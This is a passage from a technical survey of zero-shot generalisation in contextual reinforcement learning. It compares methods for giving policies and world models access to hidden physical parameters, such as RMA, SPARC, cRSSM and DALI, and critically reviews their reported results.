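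where $R$ is the reward function, and all derivatives are taken at $c_0$. The last term accounts for the change in reward that comes from reaching a different state. The algorithm draws a stored transition, picks a small random $\Delta c$, and trains on the altered transition as if the context had been $c_0 + \Delta c$. The result resembles domain randomisation over a narrow range, but without running the simulator in any new context.

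In the earlier one-step problem, the next state is $x + ba$ and the reward is $-(x + ba)^2$. If $x = 1$, $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, the next state is 0.5 and the reward is −0.25. For a gain of 1.1, CSE estimates a next state of $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, which is exact, and a reward of −0.20, which is close to the true −0.2025.

Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in the estimated returns grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$. The proof assumes that the dynamics, reward and policy are smooth and that the discount factor is small enough. In the one-step problem, the next state changes one-for-one with the current state, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount condition holds only if the action changes by no more than about 0.01 for each unit of $x$. Most of the experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee probably does not cover them.

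The experiments compared CSE with ordinary training in one context and with local domain randomisation, which runs the simulator in nearby contexts. CSE and local randomisation used shifts of size 0.1. The table gives the results for physical parameters in versions of Pendulum and CartPole with an added goal.

| Task | Parameter changed at test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Gravity | CSE and local randomisation beat ordinary training |
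| Pendulum | Rod length | All similar |
| Pendulum | Mass | Similar up to about 1.6, then ordinary training best |
| CartPole | Gravity | Ordinary training best |
| CartPole | Pole length | Local randomisation best |
| CartPole | Cart or pole mass | All similar |

CSE usually performed about as well as local randomisation, even though it never ran the simulator in another context. But neither method reliably beat ordinary training. Chapman and colleagues note that the CartPole test used gravity values far from the training value of 10, while training had shifted gravity by at most 0.1. In their tests on larger simulated robots, CSE again performed much like local randomisation, but those tests varied the desired speed, direction or position rather than the dynamics.

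Actuator inversion violates CSE's main assumption. CSE cannot differentiate with respect to a label such as "normal" or "reversed". It can differentiate with respect to a numerical gain $b$, but going from $b = 1$ to $b = -1$ is a shift of −2, twenty times the size used in the experiments. In the example above, CSE would still give the correct next state of 1.5, because the next state is linear in $b$. But it would estimate a reward of −1.25 when the true reward is −2.25, an error 400 times as large as for the shift of 0.1.

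A designer who knows the reward function could avoid this error by calculating the reward from the estimated next state. The policy would still be a problem, because the ideal action, $-x/b$, grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, and no smooth policy can follow it as $b$ changes sign.

### Narrow training, bad measurements and missing parameters

A network that receives the context can still learn the wrong relationship between context and action. Beukman and colleagues trained the Decision Adapter on eight pairs of ODE coefficients drawn from −1, 0 and 1. It generalised well at first, but its performance outside that range fell as training continued. A designer can detect this by evaluating the agent during training on contexts held out from both the training and test sets. In the ODE task with one coefficient, agents trained only on positive values also did badly on negative ones.

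The scale of the inputs can also cause problems. In another CartPole experiment, the agents trained with a single pole mass, given to the network as 1, and were tested on masses up to 100 times larger. Concatenation failed to generalise at all, and the Decision Adapter did worse than an agent without the context. Both improved considerably when Beukman and colleagues divided the mass by a larger number to keep the inputs small. They recommend dividing by a value somewhat larger than the training maximum.

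Sensor error is harder to avoid. Beukman and colleagues tested CartPole agents that had been trained with exact contexts, adding random noise to every context variable. Performance fell as the noise increased, more with concatenation than with the Decision Adapter. The Decision Adapter still outperformed an agent without the context until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.5, equivalent to 3 metres of pole length when the longest training pole was 6 metres. However, one policy can handle most pole lengths in CartPole, so these errors harm performance far less than reporting the wrong motor direction would.

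Training with noisy contexts does not always help. When the training noise also had a standard deviation of 0.5, concatenation became more robust, but the Decision Adapter got worse and its results varied widely between runs.

A policy that receives some parameters can still fail when one that nobody measured changes. Suppose the gain in the one-step problem is $b = k/m$, where $m$ is the robot's mass and $k$ its motor strength. A policy that receives $m$ and trains only with $k = 1$ learns the action $a = -mx$. If wear reduces $k$ to 0.5, the robot covers only half the distance to zero, even with a perfect mass reading. The usual precaution is to give the policy the measured parameters and randomise the others during training. If $k$ varies between 0.5 and 1.5, not knowing it reduces performance only slightly, as in the earlier example with an unknown gain. But if $k$ might be either 1 or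 −1, knowing the mass exactly does not help a memoryless policy.

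## Inferring hidden parameters from recent experience

When nobody can measure a parameter, an agent can often work it out from its own movements. In the one-step problem, the next state is $x + ba$. If the agent applies $a = 0.5$ and $x$ rises by 0.4, the gain $b$ must be 0.8. Real robots have many unknowns and noisy sensors, so designers train a network, the encoder $\phi$, to make the estimate. Each step of an episode then runs as follows:

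1. The agent keeps a context window $h_t$ of its most recent states and actions.
2. The encoder turns the window into a short list of numbers, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$.
3. The policy takes the current state and $z_t$ as input and outputs an action.
4. The newest transition enters the window and the oldest drops out.

The estimator that helped the loaded Go2 walk works this way. Methods differ mainly in what the encoder learns to output, which determines how much information about the context the policy can get.

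### Regressing the true parameters

In simulation the true parameters are available, so the simplest approach is to train the encoder to output them. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, did this in a method called UP-OSI (universal policy with online system identification). They first trained a policy with the true parameters $c$ as an extra input. They then trained an encoder on windows of three steps to minimise

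$$L = \lVert \phi(h) - c \rVert^2$$

At first the combined system did much worse than the policy given the true parameters. The encoder had been trained only on data from a policy acting on correct values. At test time, a small error in its estimate made the robot move in ways missing from that data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the encoder's own estimates, labelled the resulting movements with the true parameters, and retrained the encoder on the old and new data together. After a few rounds, UP-OSI performed nearly as well as the policy given the true values on four simulated tasks, including balancing a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass and hopping on a floor of unknown friction.

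Estimates in physical units are easy to check against a known load. But the encoder has to recover every listed parameter, even those that don't matter for control, and it has no output for unlisted ones. Some parameters are also impossible to separate. Suppose the gain $b$ is the product of motor strength $k$ and gear ratio $r$. A strong motor in a low gear ($k = 2$, $r = 0.5$) and a weak motor in a high gear ($k = 0.5$, $r = 2$) both give $b = 1$, so the robot moves identically. If the two are equally likely, the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, $k = r = 1.25$. This implies a gain of 1.56, so the policy chooses $a = -0.64x$ and leaves 36 per cent of the distance uncovered.

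Averaging does more harm when the sign of the gain is uncertain. Suppose that, given the recent window, there is a 70 per cent chance that $b = 1$ and a 30 per cent chance that $b = -1$. The average is 0.4, and the best action under the earlier hedging formula is a cautious $a = -0.4x$. A policy trained on a range of true gains, however, treats 0.4 as a weak motor and pushes harder, with $a = -2.5x$. Its average cost is 5.25 times the cost of doing nothing, compared with 0.84 times for the hedged action. Training the policy on the encoder's estimates instead of the true values reduces this problem, because the policy can learn how reliable each estimate is.

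### Copying a teacher's code

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, replaced the physical parameters with a code that a teacher had learned. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and the robot was the A1, which has four legs and weighs 12 kg. Training had two phases, both in simulation:

1. A teacher encoder $g$ compresses 17 values into eight numbers. The 17 values are the load's mass and position, the strengths of the twelve motors, the friction and the terrain height. Reinforcement learning trains $g$ together with the walking policy, so the eight numbers come to represent whatever helps the policy walk.
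2. The policy and $g$ stay fixed. A second encoder $\phi$ takes the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and learns to reproduce the eight numbers.

The loss in the second phase is

$$L = \lVert \phi(h) - g(c) \rVert^2$$

As in UP-OSI, the training data come from a policy running on the encoder's own imperfect estimates.

The teacher's code can leave out distinctions that do not affect the action. For example, the two combinations of motor and gear require the same behaviour, so they can share a code, and the encoder no longer has to distinguish them. The code also leaves out any information that the teacher never learned to use.

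In simulation, Kumar and colleagues tested each method with three trained policies and 1,000 episodes per policy. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, and the parameters changed about once a second.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 values directly | 56.5% |
| RMA with the encoder switched off | 52.1% |

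Estimating the physical values directly did worse than plain domain randomisation, so an agent can do worse with a poor estimate than with none. The frequent changes made the test especially hard for slow or unreliable estimators.

With RMA, the real A1 robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training had only included loads of up to 6 kg. With the encoder switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot rarely fell but did not move forward. Each condition had at most five trials.

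### Predicting the next state

UP-OSI and RMA both need the true parameters during training, which recordings from real hardware rarely include. An encoder that learns by prediction needs only transitions from the same context. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called CaDM. Its encoder turns recent actions and changes of state into $z$. A forward model $f$ uses $z$ to predict the next state, and a backward model $f'$ uses it to recover the previous one. All three networks train together to minimise

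$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\left[\log f(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, z) + \beta \log f'(s_i \mid s_{i+1}, a_i, z)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backward term. The same $z$ has to serve for $M$ future steps, which favours lasting properties such as mass over details of the current movement. The backward term is meant to stop the encoder from specialising too much in the forward transitions it has seen. On Cheetah, the full loss did better than forward prediction alone.

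This objective preserves information in proportion to how much it affects prediction. That works well for reversed motors, which are easy to detect, but a slight shift in balance may barely affect the next state and still determine whether a robot falls. The encoder may also represent a change that strongly affects the next state but makes no difference to the best action.

Lee and colleagues tested CaDM on parameters outside the training ranges. On Cheetah with altered body masses, adding CaDM to an agent that plans with a learned model raised the average return from 2,020 to 7,087. They also gave $z$ to policies trained with PPO and compared it with other extra inputs. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The "far" contexts lay further outside the training range than the "near" ones.

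| Extra input to PPO | Cheetah, near | Pendulum, near | Pendulum, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 808 | −1,113 | −1,357 |
| Raw recent transitions | 361 | −476 | −488 |
| Context trained on return | 642 | −645 | −1,137 |
| Context from probing the environment first | 895 | −374 | −257 |
| CaDM | 1,224 | −280 | −426 |

Adding raw transitions to the policy's input made it worse on Cheetah, so extra history helped only when it was processed well. But the Cheetah returns varied so much between runs (standard deviations of about 550 without extra input and 630 with CaDM) that the ranking is uncertain.

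Training the encoder through prediction has become common. DALI, which adds an inferred context to a world model, and DMA*-SH, the shared-hypernetwork method of Benad and colleagues, also do this.

### Training on reward

The encoder can also learn from the same objective as the agent. PEARL, a meta-learning method that Rakelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the encoder through the critic. The encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid h)$ instead of a single estimate, and its loss is

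$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\left(Q(s,a,z) - r - \gamma V(s',z)\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(z \mid h)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term is the critic's error, where $Q$ is its estimate of the return from an action and $V$ its estimate of the return from the next state. The KL term measures how far $q$ is from a standard Gaussian distribution. It penalises the encoder for storing information, so the encoder learns to keep only details that improve the return estimates enough to outweigh the penalty. PEARL normally collects one or more trajectories in the new environment before it settles on $z$, which makes it a few-shot method. It is zero-shot only if the agent updates $z$ during the first episode and the evaluation includes that whole episode.

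VariBAD, a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, trains a recurrent encoder to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode $\tau$, including steps that have not happened yet:

$$L_t = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid h_t)}\left[\log p(\tau \mid z)\right] + \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid h_t)\,\Vert\,q(z \mid h_{t-1})\right)$$

This is a variational objective, which trains an approximate distribution over something the agent cannot observe. The distribution is initially a standard Gaussian, and each update starts from the previous distribution, so the estimate of $z$ changes only as much as new evidence justifies. VariBAD keeps information about both dynamics and reward, even if it does not help the current policy. The policy receives the mean and spread of $q$, so it can learn to be cautious or to test the environment while the spread is wide. Because a Gaussian has a single peak, it suits a quantity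 like mass better than the direction of a motor that runs either forwards or backwards.

Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that zero-shot agents should learn the context through the policy. An agent that can practise in a new environment may try new behaviour there, so a full description of the dynamics is useful to it. A zero-shot agent keeps the same policy, so it needs only the information that this policy uses. In their method, the policy's loss trains the encoder directly:

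$$L = L_\pi(s, z), \qquad z = \phi(h)$$

The encoder reduces each of up to 20 transitions to a pair of numbers and averages the pairs. Ndir and colleagues compared it with an encoder that had first learned to predict the next state and then stayed fixed while the policy trained. The scores below are interquartile means over ten training runs. A random agent scores 0, and an agent trained only in the default context scores 1.

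| Task and parameter | Policy loss, interpolation | Prediction, interpolation | Policy loss, extrapolation | Prediction, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between actions | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum, length | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Ant, torso mass | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |

MountainCar, where a car has to climb a steep hill, is the only task in which the parameter changes sign. Engine power ranged from −5 to 5 in training and from −10 to 10 at test. The policy-loss agent learned the training contexts much better than the prediction agent but did worse in new ones. The researchers also recovered the true engine power more accurately from the policy-loss agent's code, with a mean squared error of 15.9 against 24.9 for the prediction agent's. The policy-loss agent's code therefore held more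 information about engine power, so its poorer results in new contexts probably came from how the policy used unfamiliar codes.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss, because the encoders also differ in when they were trained, one alongside the policy and the other before it.

### Three training signals on a pendulum and a robot arm

Iannotta and colleagues removed this difference by training every encoder alongside its policy, with domain randomisation. They compared the true parameters, next-state prediction and the policy's loss as training signals for the encoders. They also trained a memoryless baseline policy with domain randomisation and no context, and another policy that received the true context.

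On Pendulum, they varied gravity, rod length and mass from 0.1 to 2 times their normal values, separately and together. They tried three kinds of encoder: one that averages over transitions, an LSTM, and a Transformer, which can give more weight to informative transitions. The table gives average returns over ten training runs with the Transformer, where values closer to zero are better.

| Varied parameters | True context | No context | True parameters as target | Prediction | Policy loss |
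|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | −148 | −175 | −163 | −175 | −165 |
| Length | −160 | −348 | −212 | −240 | −221 |
| Length and mass | −240 | −530 | −283 | −356 | −258 |
| All three | −384 | −575 | −420 | −415 | −382 |

When all three parameters varied, the policy-loss agent matched the agent with the true context. Inference helped little when only mass varied, because the baseline was already close to the best score. The encoder's architecture also mattered. With the averaging encoder, the agent trained on true parameters scored −374 when mass varied, far worse than the baseline's −175.

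The second task used a real Franka Emika Panda arm, which had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In the first experiment, the hidden parameters were the box's mass and its friction with the table and with the pushing tool. The second experiment also moved the centre of mass by up to 4 cm. The researchers trained each method three times with an LSTM encoder, for a million simulated steps per run. They tested the policies on the arm with three table surfaces and four differently filled boxes, running five episodes for each of the twelve combinations.

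| Training signal | Fixed centre: simulation | Fixed centre: real arm | Varied centre: simulation | Varied centre: real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no context) | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| True parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Prediction | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Policy loss | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

The prediction method had the best average return on the real arm in both experiments. The policy-loss method had the best individual policies, which succeeded in 92 per cent of real trials with a fixed centre of mass and 63 per cent with a varied one. But in the second experiment, one of its three runs never learned the task, even in simulation, which lowered its average.

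The results of Iannotta and colleagues are less uniform than their conclusion that context-aware policies beat the baseline in every setting. With a varied centre of mass, two of the three methods had a lower average return on the real arm than the baseline, and no better success rates. Three training runs are also too few to rank the methods reliably. The study also did not include a domain-randomised policy with memory, such as the LSTM policy of Peng and colleagues, so it does not establish whether a separate estimate is better than memory alone.

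### Training the teacher and the encoder together

RMA's two phases require the designer to choose one version of the teacher before the encoder starts to learn. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, combined the phases. SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) trains two policies at the same time:

1. The expert policy receives the current observation and a code $g(c)$ made from the true context. A variant of SAC trains it.
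2. The adapter policy receives the observation and a code $\phi(h)$ made from the last 50 observations and actions. Its encoder learns to match $g(c)$, using the same loss as RMA, and it regularly copies its other layers from the expert.
3. The adapter policy collects the training data, so the encoder learns from the situations that its own mistakes produce.

After training, the agent needs only the adapter policy. The target $g(c)$ changes while the expert learns, which could make the encoder's task harder. Grooten and colleagues suggest that these changes may instead keep the encoder from overfitting to a single teacher.

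The researchers tested SPARC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. An algorithm ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their physical properties were, and they held out the most unusual fifth, including a kart and a heavy pickup truck. The agents trained on the other 400 or so. The baselines were a policy with only the current observation, a policy with the raw history, RMA, and a policy with the true context. The table gives results for the held-out cars over three training runs. Each cell shows the share of cars that completed a lap, then the average ratio of lap time to that of the game's built-in driver, with cars that did not finish counted as 2.0.

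| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 95.2%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
| Raw history | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
| RMA | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| True context | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

SPARC was the most reliable of the agents that had no access to the context. Its advantage over RMA was largest on the Nürburgring, a difficult 25 km track, though its lap times there were no better than those of the raw-history policy. On the familiar cars, the raw-history policy was faster than SPARC on all three tracks, so SPARC's advantage was limited to unusual cars.

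In a more controlled test, one car's engine power and mass varied from 75 to 125 per cent of normal in training and from 50 to 150 per cent at test. Outside the training range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.9 per cent of settings and RMA in 99.2 per cent. SPARC also had a lower average lap-time ratio, 0.991 against RMA's 1.000.

An update to the game's physics let the researchers test the policies on a change they had not designed. On Grand Valley, SPARC finished with 97 per cent of held-out cars after the update, down from 98 per cent before it. RMA's share fell from 95 to 82 per cent, and the raw-history policy's fell from 94 to 73 per cent.

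The last test used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with wind as the hidden parameter. The range of winds in testing was twice as wide as in training. The table shows returns in winds outside the training range, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Raw history | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
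| RMA | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| True context | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

SPARC's lead over the observation-only policy on Walker is much smaller than the standard error of about 260. The evidence for SPARC is therefore stronger in Gran Turismo than in MuJoCo. Letting the adapter policy collect the data seems to have helped. When the expert collected it instead, the share of held-out cars that finished on the Nürburgring fell from 89 to 85 per cent.

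### How inference fails, and how to detect it

Every episode begins with an empty window, so the agent of Ndir and colleagues receives $z = 0$ until it has completed one transition. But during training, its encoder draws on up to 20 stored transitions from any episode in the same context, so it rarely has to work with only one or two. Iannotta and colleagues used the same arrangement and found that shorter windows did slightly better in most cases. With a Transformer trained on true parameters, the average Pendulum return was −391 with ten transitions and −432 with thirty. They attribute the difference to the longer time the agent spends acting on incomplete information. The loss is concentrated at the start of the episode, so it shows up when reward is plotted against time step. Training on partly filled windows should help, although the agent still has no evidence for its first action.

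A window can also be too short to average out noise, and the estimate then typically jumps around while the true context stays constant. In the earlier one-step problem with noise, a single test action of 0.1 gave the wrong sign for $b$ about 16 per cent of the time. Four such actions reduce the error rate to about 2 per cent, and nine to about 0.1 per cent. In SPARC's wind tests, a history of 50 steps gave a higher return than shorter or longer histories.

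Lengthening the window does not help if the actions reveal nothing about the parameter. When $a = 0$, the next state is $x$ whatever the gain $b$. An agent that has brought $x$ to zero stops acting, so its window fills with transitions that carry no information about $b$. An encoder trained on squared error then predicts the average gain across its training contexts. If normal and reversed motors were equally common in training, that average is zero, and the agent has no usable estimate when a sudden disturbance occurs.

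The same problem occurs on real robots. When the A1 walked onto an oily plastic sheet, the estimated code changed only after its feet began to slip. The robot still crossed in 90 per cent of runs, but it could not have detected the oil in advance from its joints and feet. A robot arm likewise learns nothing about a box's friction until it touches the box. One remedy is to train a separate policy that probes the environment first. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this approach did best on Pendulum far outside the training range but did worse than CaDM on Cheetah. Probing also takes time and may be unsafe, for example if a robot has to slip to measure friction.

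A designer can find the source of a failure by changing only the estimate. In the RMA test, replacing the estimated code with the true one raised success from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent, so inference errors had lowered success by less than three percentage points. Switching the encoder off lowered success to 52.1 per cent, which confirms that the policy was using the code. If neither change affects the score, the policy is probably ignoring its estimate.

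The true context is a less reliable standard for this check outside the training range. Yu and colleagues trained a cart-pole agent on poles up to 0.8 m long, then tested it on poles up to 1.4 m with heavier weights attached. The policy did much better with the encoder's estimates than with the true values. They suggest that the encoder's estimate varied over time, which switched the policy between behaviours it had already learned.

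On two of the three Gran Turismo tracks, the agent given the true context also finished with fewer of the unusual cars than SPARC did. Grooten and colleagues think SPARC's memory helped it in the engine-power test. But on those two tracks, the agent with the true context also did worse than the observation-only policy, and neither of them has a memory. A likelier explanation is that its policy network had never received such unusual context values and responded badly to them.

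## Learning a world model that takes context into account

The agents described so far mostly learn a policy directly from experience in the environment. An agent with a world model instead learns to predict its environment, then trains its policy on the predictions. Context matters at both stages, because a policy trained in a learned simulator with the wrong gravity will be suited to that gravity. The main contextual world models build on DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks without changing its settings.

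### Training on imagined trajectories

DreamerV3's world model describes the situation at step $t$ in two parts. A deterministic memory $h_t$ carries information forward from earlier steps. A stochastic state $z_t$ represents the current observation, and its random values let the model express uncertainty. These symbols are standard for Dreamer and are unrelated to the context window $h_t$ and inferred context $z_t$ in methods such as RMA. Three networks produce the two parts:

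$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The sequence model $f$ updates the memory $h_t$. The encoder $q$ infers the stochastic state $z_t$ using the new observation $o_t$, which may be an image or a list of measurements, while the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone. Other networks, called prediction heads, use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.

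The world model learns from stored experience. One part of its loss penalises errors by the prediction heads. Another trains $p$ to match $q$, so that the model can continue a trajectory without new observations. A third part, with a tenth of the weight, makes the encoder's output easier to predict.

The policy then trains on trajectories that the model generates:

1. The encoder turns a stored observation into a starting state.
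2. The policy network, or actor, chooses an action from $h_t$ and $z_t$.
3. The sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor samples the next stochastic state.
4. The prediction heads supply the reward and the chance that the episode continues.
5. After about 15 steps, a critic estimates the rewards still to come.
6. The actor learns to favour actions that did better than the critic had estimated, and the critic learns to estimate the resulting returns.

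The return at each imagined step combines predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma n_t\left[(1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $n_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the imagined rewards get most of the weight. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without first simulating their consequences.

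*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that a successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings. The contextual methods below use DreamerV3.

### Why appending the context burdens the memory

The simplest way to give Dreamer the context $c$ is to append it to every observation $o_t$. Only the encoder then receives $c$ directly. An imagined trajectory contains no observations, so the encoder does not run after the first step. The model keeps simulating the right gravity only if the encoder put it into the starting state and the memory preserves it.

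If the context is a gain of 1.0 and the memory loses 2 per cent of the stored value at every step, the model is simulating a gain of 0.74 by the fifteenth step. This error also affects the actor and critic, because they receive only $h_t$ and $z_t$. The model must also use some of its capacity to reconstruct the context along with the rest of the observation.

Prasanna and colleagues avoid this dependence with the contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), which supplies the true context at every imagined step. The sequence model becomes

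$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c)$$

and the prediction heads, actor and critic also take $c$ as an input.

| Component | Context appended to observation | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Direct | Through $h_t$ |
| Sequence model | Through the previous state | Direct |
| Dynamics predictor | Through $h_t$ | Through $h_t$ |
| Prediction heads | Through $h_t$ and $z_t$ | Direct |
| Actor and critic | Through $h_t$ and $z_t$ | Direct |

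Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the recorded observations. With $s_t$ standing for $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the bound is

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}, c) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t, c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\text{KL}\left(q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}, c)\,\Vert\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c)\right)\right]\right)$$

The first term rises when the model reconstructs observations accurately. The second penalises the gap between the state inferred with the latest observation and the state predicted without it. Both terms are conditioned on the context, so the model does not need to store it in $s_t$. The objective has similar terms for the reward and the end of the episode.

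### Imagining the same situation under another context

cRSSM takes the context as a separate input, so a researcher can change it partway through a trajectory. The model infers a state from a real episode, then continues the trajectory in imagination with a different value for gravity or pole length.

Prasanna and colleagues tested this ability on images of CartPole, where the pole length is visible. Training covered lengths from 0.35 to 0.75. Given an image of a pole of length 0.1, cRSSM reconstructed a short, slightly blurred pole, while the model with the appended context produced the shortest pole from the training range. For a length of 1.0, cRSSM added some pixels beyond the longest training pole, while the other model again stopped at the limit of the training range. When the supplied length contradicted the image, cRSSM's reconstruction followed the supplied length more closely.

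These examples are individual reconstructed images, so they are better evidence of how the model renders a pole than of how it simulates the pole's motion. As a next step, Prasanna and colleagues propose training policies on trajectories with altered contexts.

### CartPole and Walker with the true context

The main experiments compared cRSSM with two other methods, appended context and hidden context. The hidden-context method is ordinary DreamerV3 trained by domain randomisation. Each agent trained on 100 contexts, with ten random seeds per method. Gravity varied in both tasks, either alone or together with a second parameter (pole length in CartPole, actuator strength in Walker). A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a specialist trained in the same or a similar context.

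All three methods scored at least 0.92 inside the training ranges. They scored at least 0.97 outside the ranges on CartPole with state features (numerical measurements). The table gives the interquartile means for the harder extrapolation tests.

| Task and observations | Varied | Hidden context | Appended context | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pixels | Length | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
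| CartPole, pixels | Gravity and length | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, features | Gravity | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Walker, features | Actuator strength | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, features | Both | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Walker, pixels | Gravity | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, pixels | Actuator strength | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Walker, pixels | Both | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

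cRSSM did best on CartPole from pixels, although 0.374 is still a poor score. On Walker its advantage was less consistent. With features and both parameters varied, it scored 0.087 less than the agent that never received the context. From pixels, appending the context did slightly better than cRSSM in all three extrapolation tests, so the extra burden on the memory had no visible cost there. cRSSM did lead from pixels when one parameter was inside its range and the other outside, with 0.843 against 0.823 for appended context and 0.772 for hidden context.

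In Walker, varying the context during training usually mattered more than showing it to the agent. When both parameters varied at test time and agents observed features, a Dreamer agent trained only in the default context scored 0.520, compared with 0.764 for one trained in varied contexts without being shown the context.

One possible reason is that the current state already reveals much of the context, as in the windy grid of Smirnov and colleagues. They also tested a point mass that a hidden force pulls towards one of four corners. With all four corners equally likely, knowing the right one improved the best possible prediction of the next state by 1.006 on their measure. In the states reached by a randomly acting agent, the improvement was only 0.109, because the mass was already moving towards the corner. Resetting its position every ten steps raised the improvement to 0.143, and resetting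 both position and velocity raised it to 0.473. Velocity therefore probably carried much of the evidence about which corner it was.

In another of their tasks, the hidden parameter was the chance that an action fails. The improvement was small (0.062) even with every context weighted equally, because the contexts differed little in their effect on the next state. Both tests used random actions, so it is unknown how far the results apply to a trained Walker agent.

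### DALI: inferring the context for the world model

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, removed the need to measure the context. Their method, DALI, adds an encoder $g$ that turns the last $K$ steps into eight numbers:

$$\hat{c}_t = g(o_{t-K:t}, a_{t-K:t-1})$$

The encoder is a small transformer that raises the total number of parameters from 15.73 million to 16.45 million. Early in an episode, when the history is shorter than the window, zeros fill the rest. The encoder is also trained on these partly filled windows.

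A forward-dynamics loss trains the encoder together with a small prediction network $F$:

$$L_{\text{FD}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert o_{t+1} - F(o_t, a_t, \hat{c}_t)\right\rVert^2$$

As in CaDM, the encoder learns by helping to predict what happens next, but here the predictor is separate from Dreamer's own world model.

An optional cross-modal loss links the inferred context to Dreamer's stochastic state:

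$$L_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert z_t - W_z\hat{c}_t\right\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \hat{c}_t - W_c z_t\right\rVert^2$$

Each of the learned matrices $W_z$ and $W_c$ maps one representation to a reconstruction of the other. The first term discourages the encoder from giving the same output in every context. It may also cause $\hat{c}_t$ to encode short-lived details, because $z_t$ changes with every observation while the context stays constant.

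Röder and colleagues connect the encoder to Dreamer in two ways. Shallow integration passes $\hat{c}_t$ only to Dreamer's encoder, as appended context does. Deep integration passes it to the sequence model, prediction heads, actor and critic, as in cRSSM. During real interaction, $\hat{c}_t$ updates at every step, but during an imagined trajectory it keeps its starting value. With shallow integration, it affects only the starting state of that trajectory.

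Shallow integration therefore has the same weakness that cRSSM was designed to avoid. But it performed well enough on Ball-in-Cup and Walker that Röder and colleagues used it for all their main results. They suggest that limiting the role of $\hat{c}_t$ makes the world model less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

### What the theorem covers

Röder and colleagues also prove that about $1/\delta^2$ training windows, each with a length proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$, are enough for the encoder to extract all but a share $\delta$ of the information about the context. Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the influence of past steps fades, not the $\lambda$ in Dreamer's returns. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, they suggest windows of about 64 steps, compared with full episodes of 1,000.

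The result depends on several assumptions:

- The context is continuous and stays fixed within an episode.
- A small change in the context causes at most a proportionally small change in the transition probabilities.
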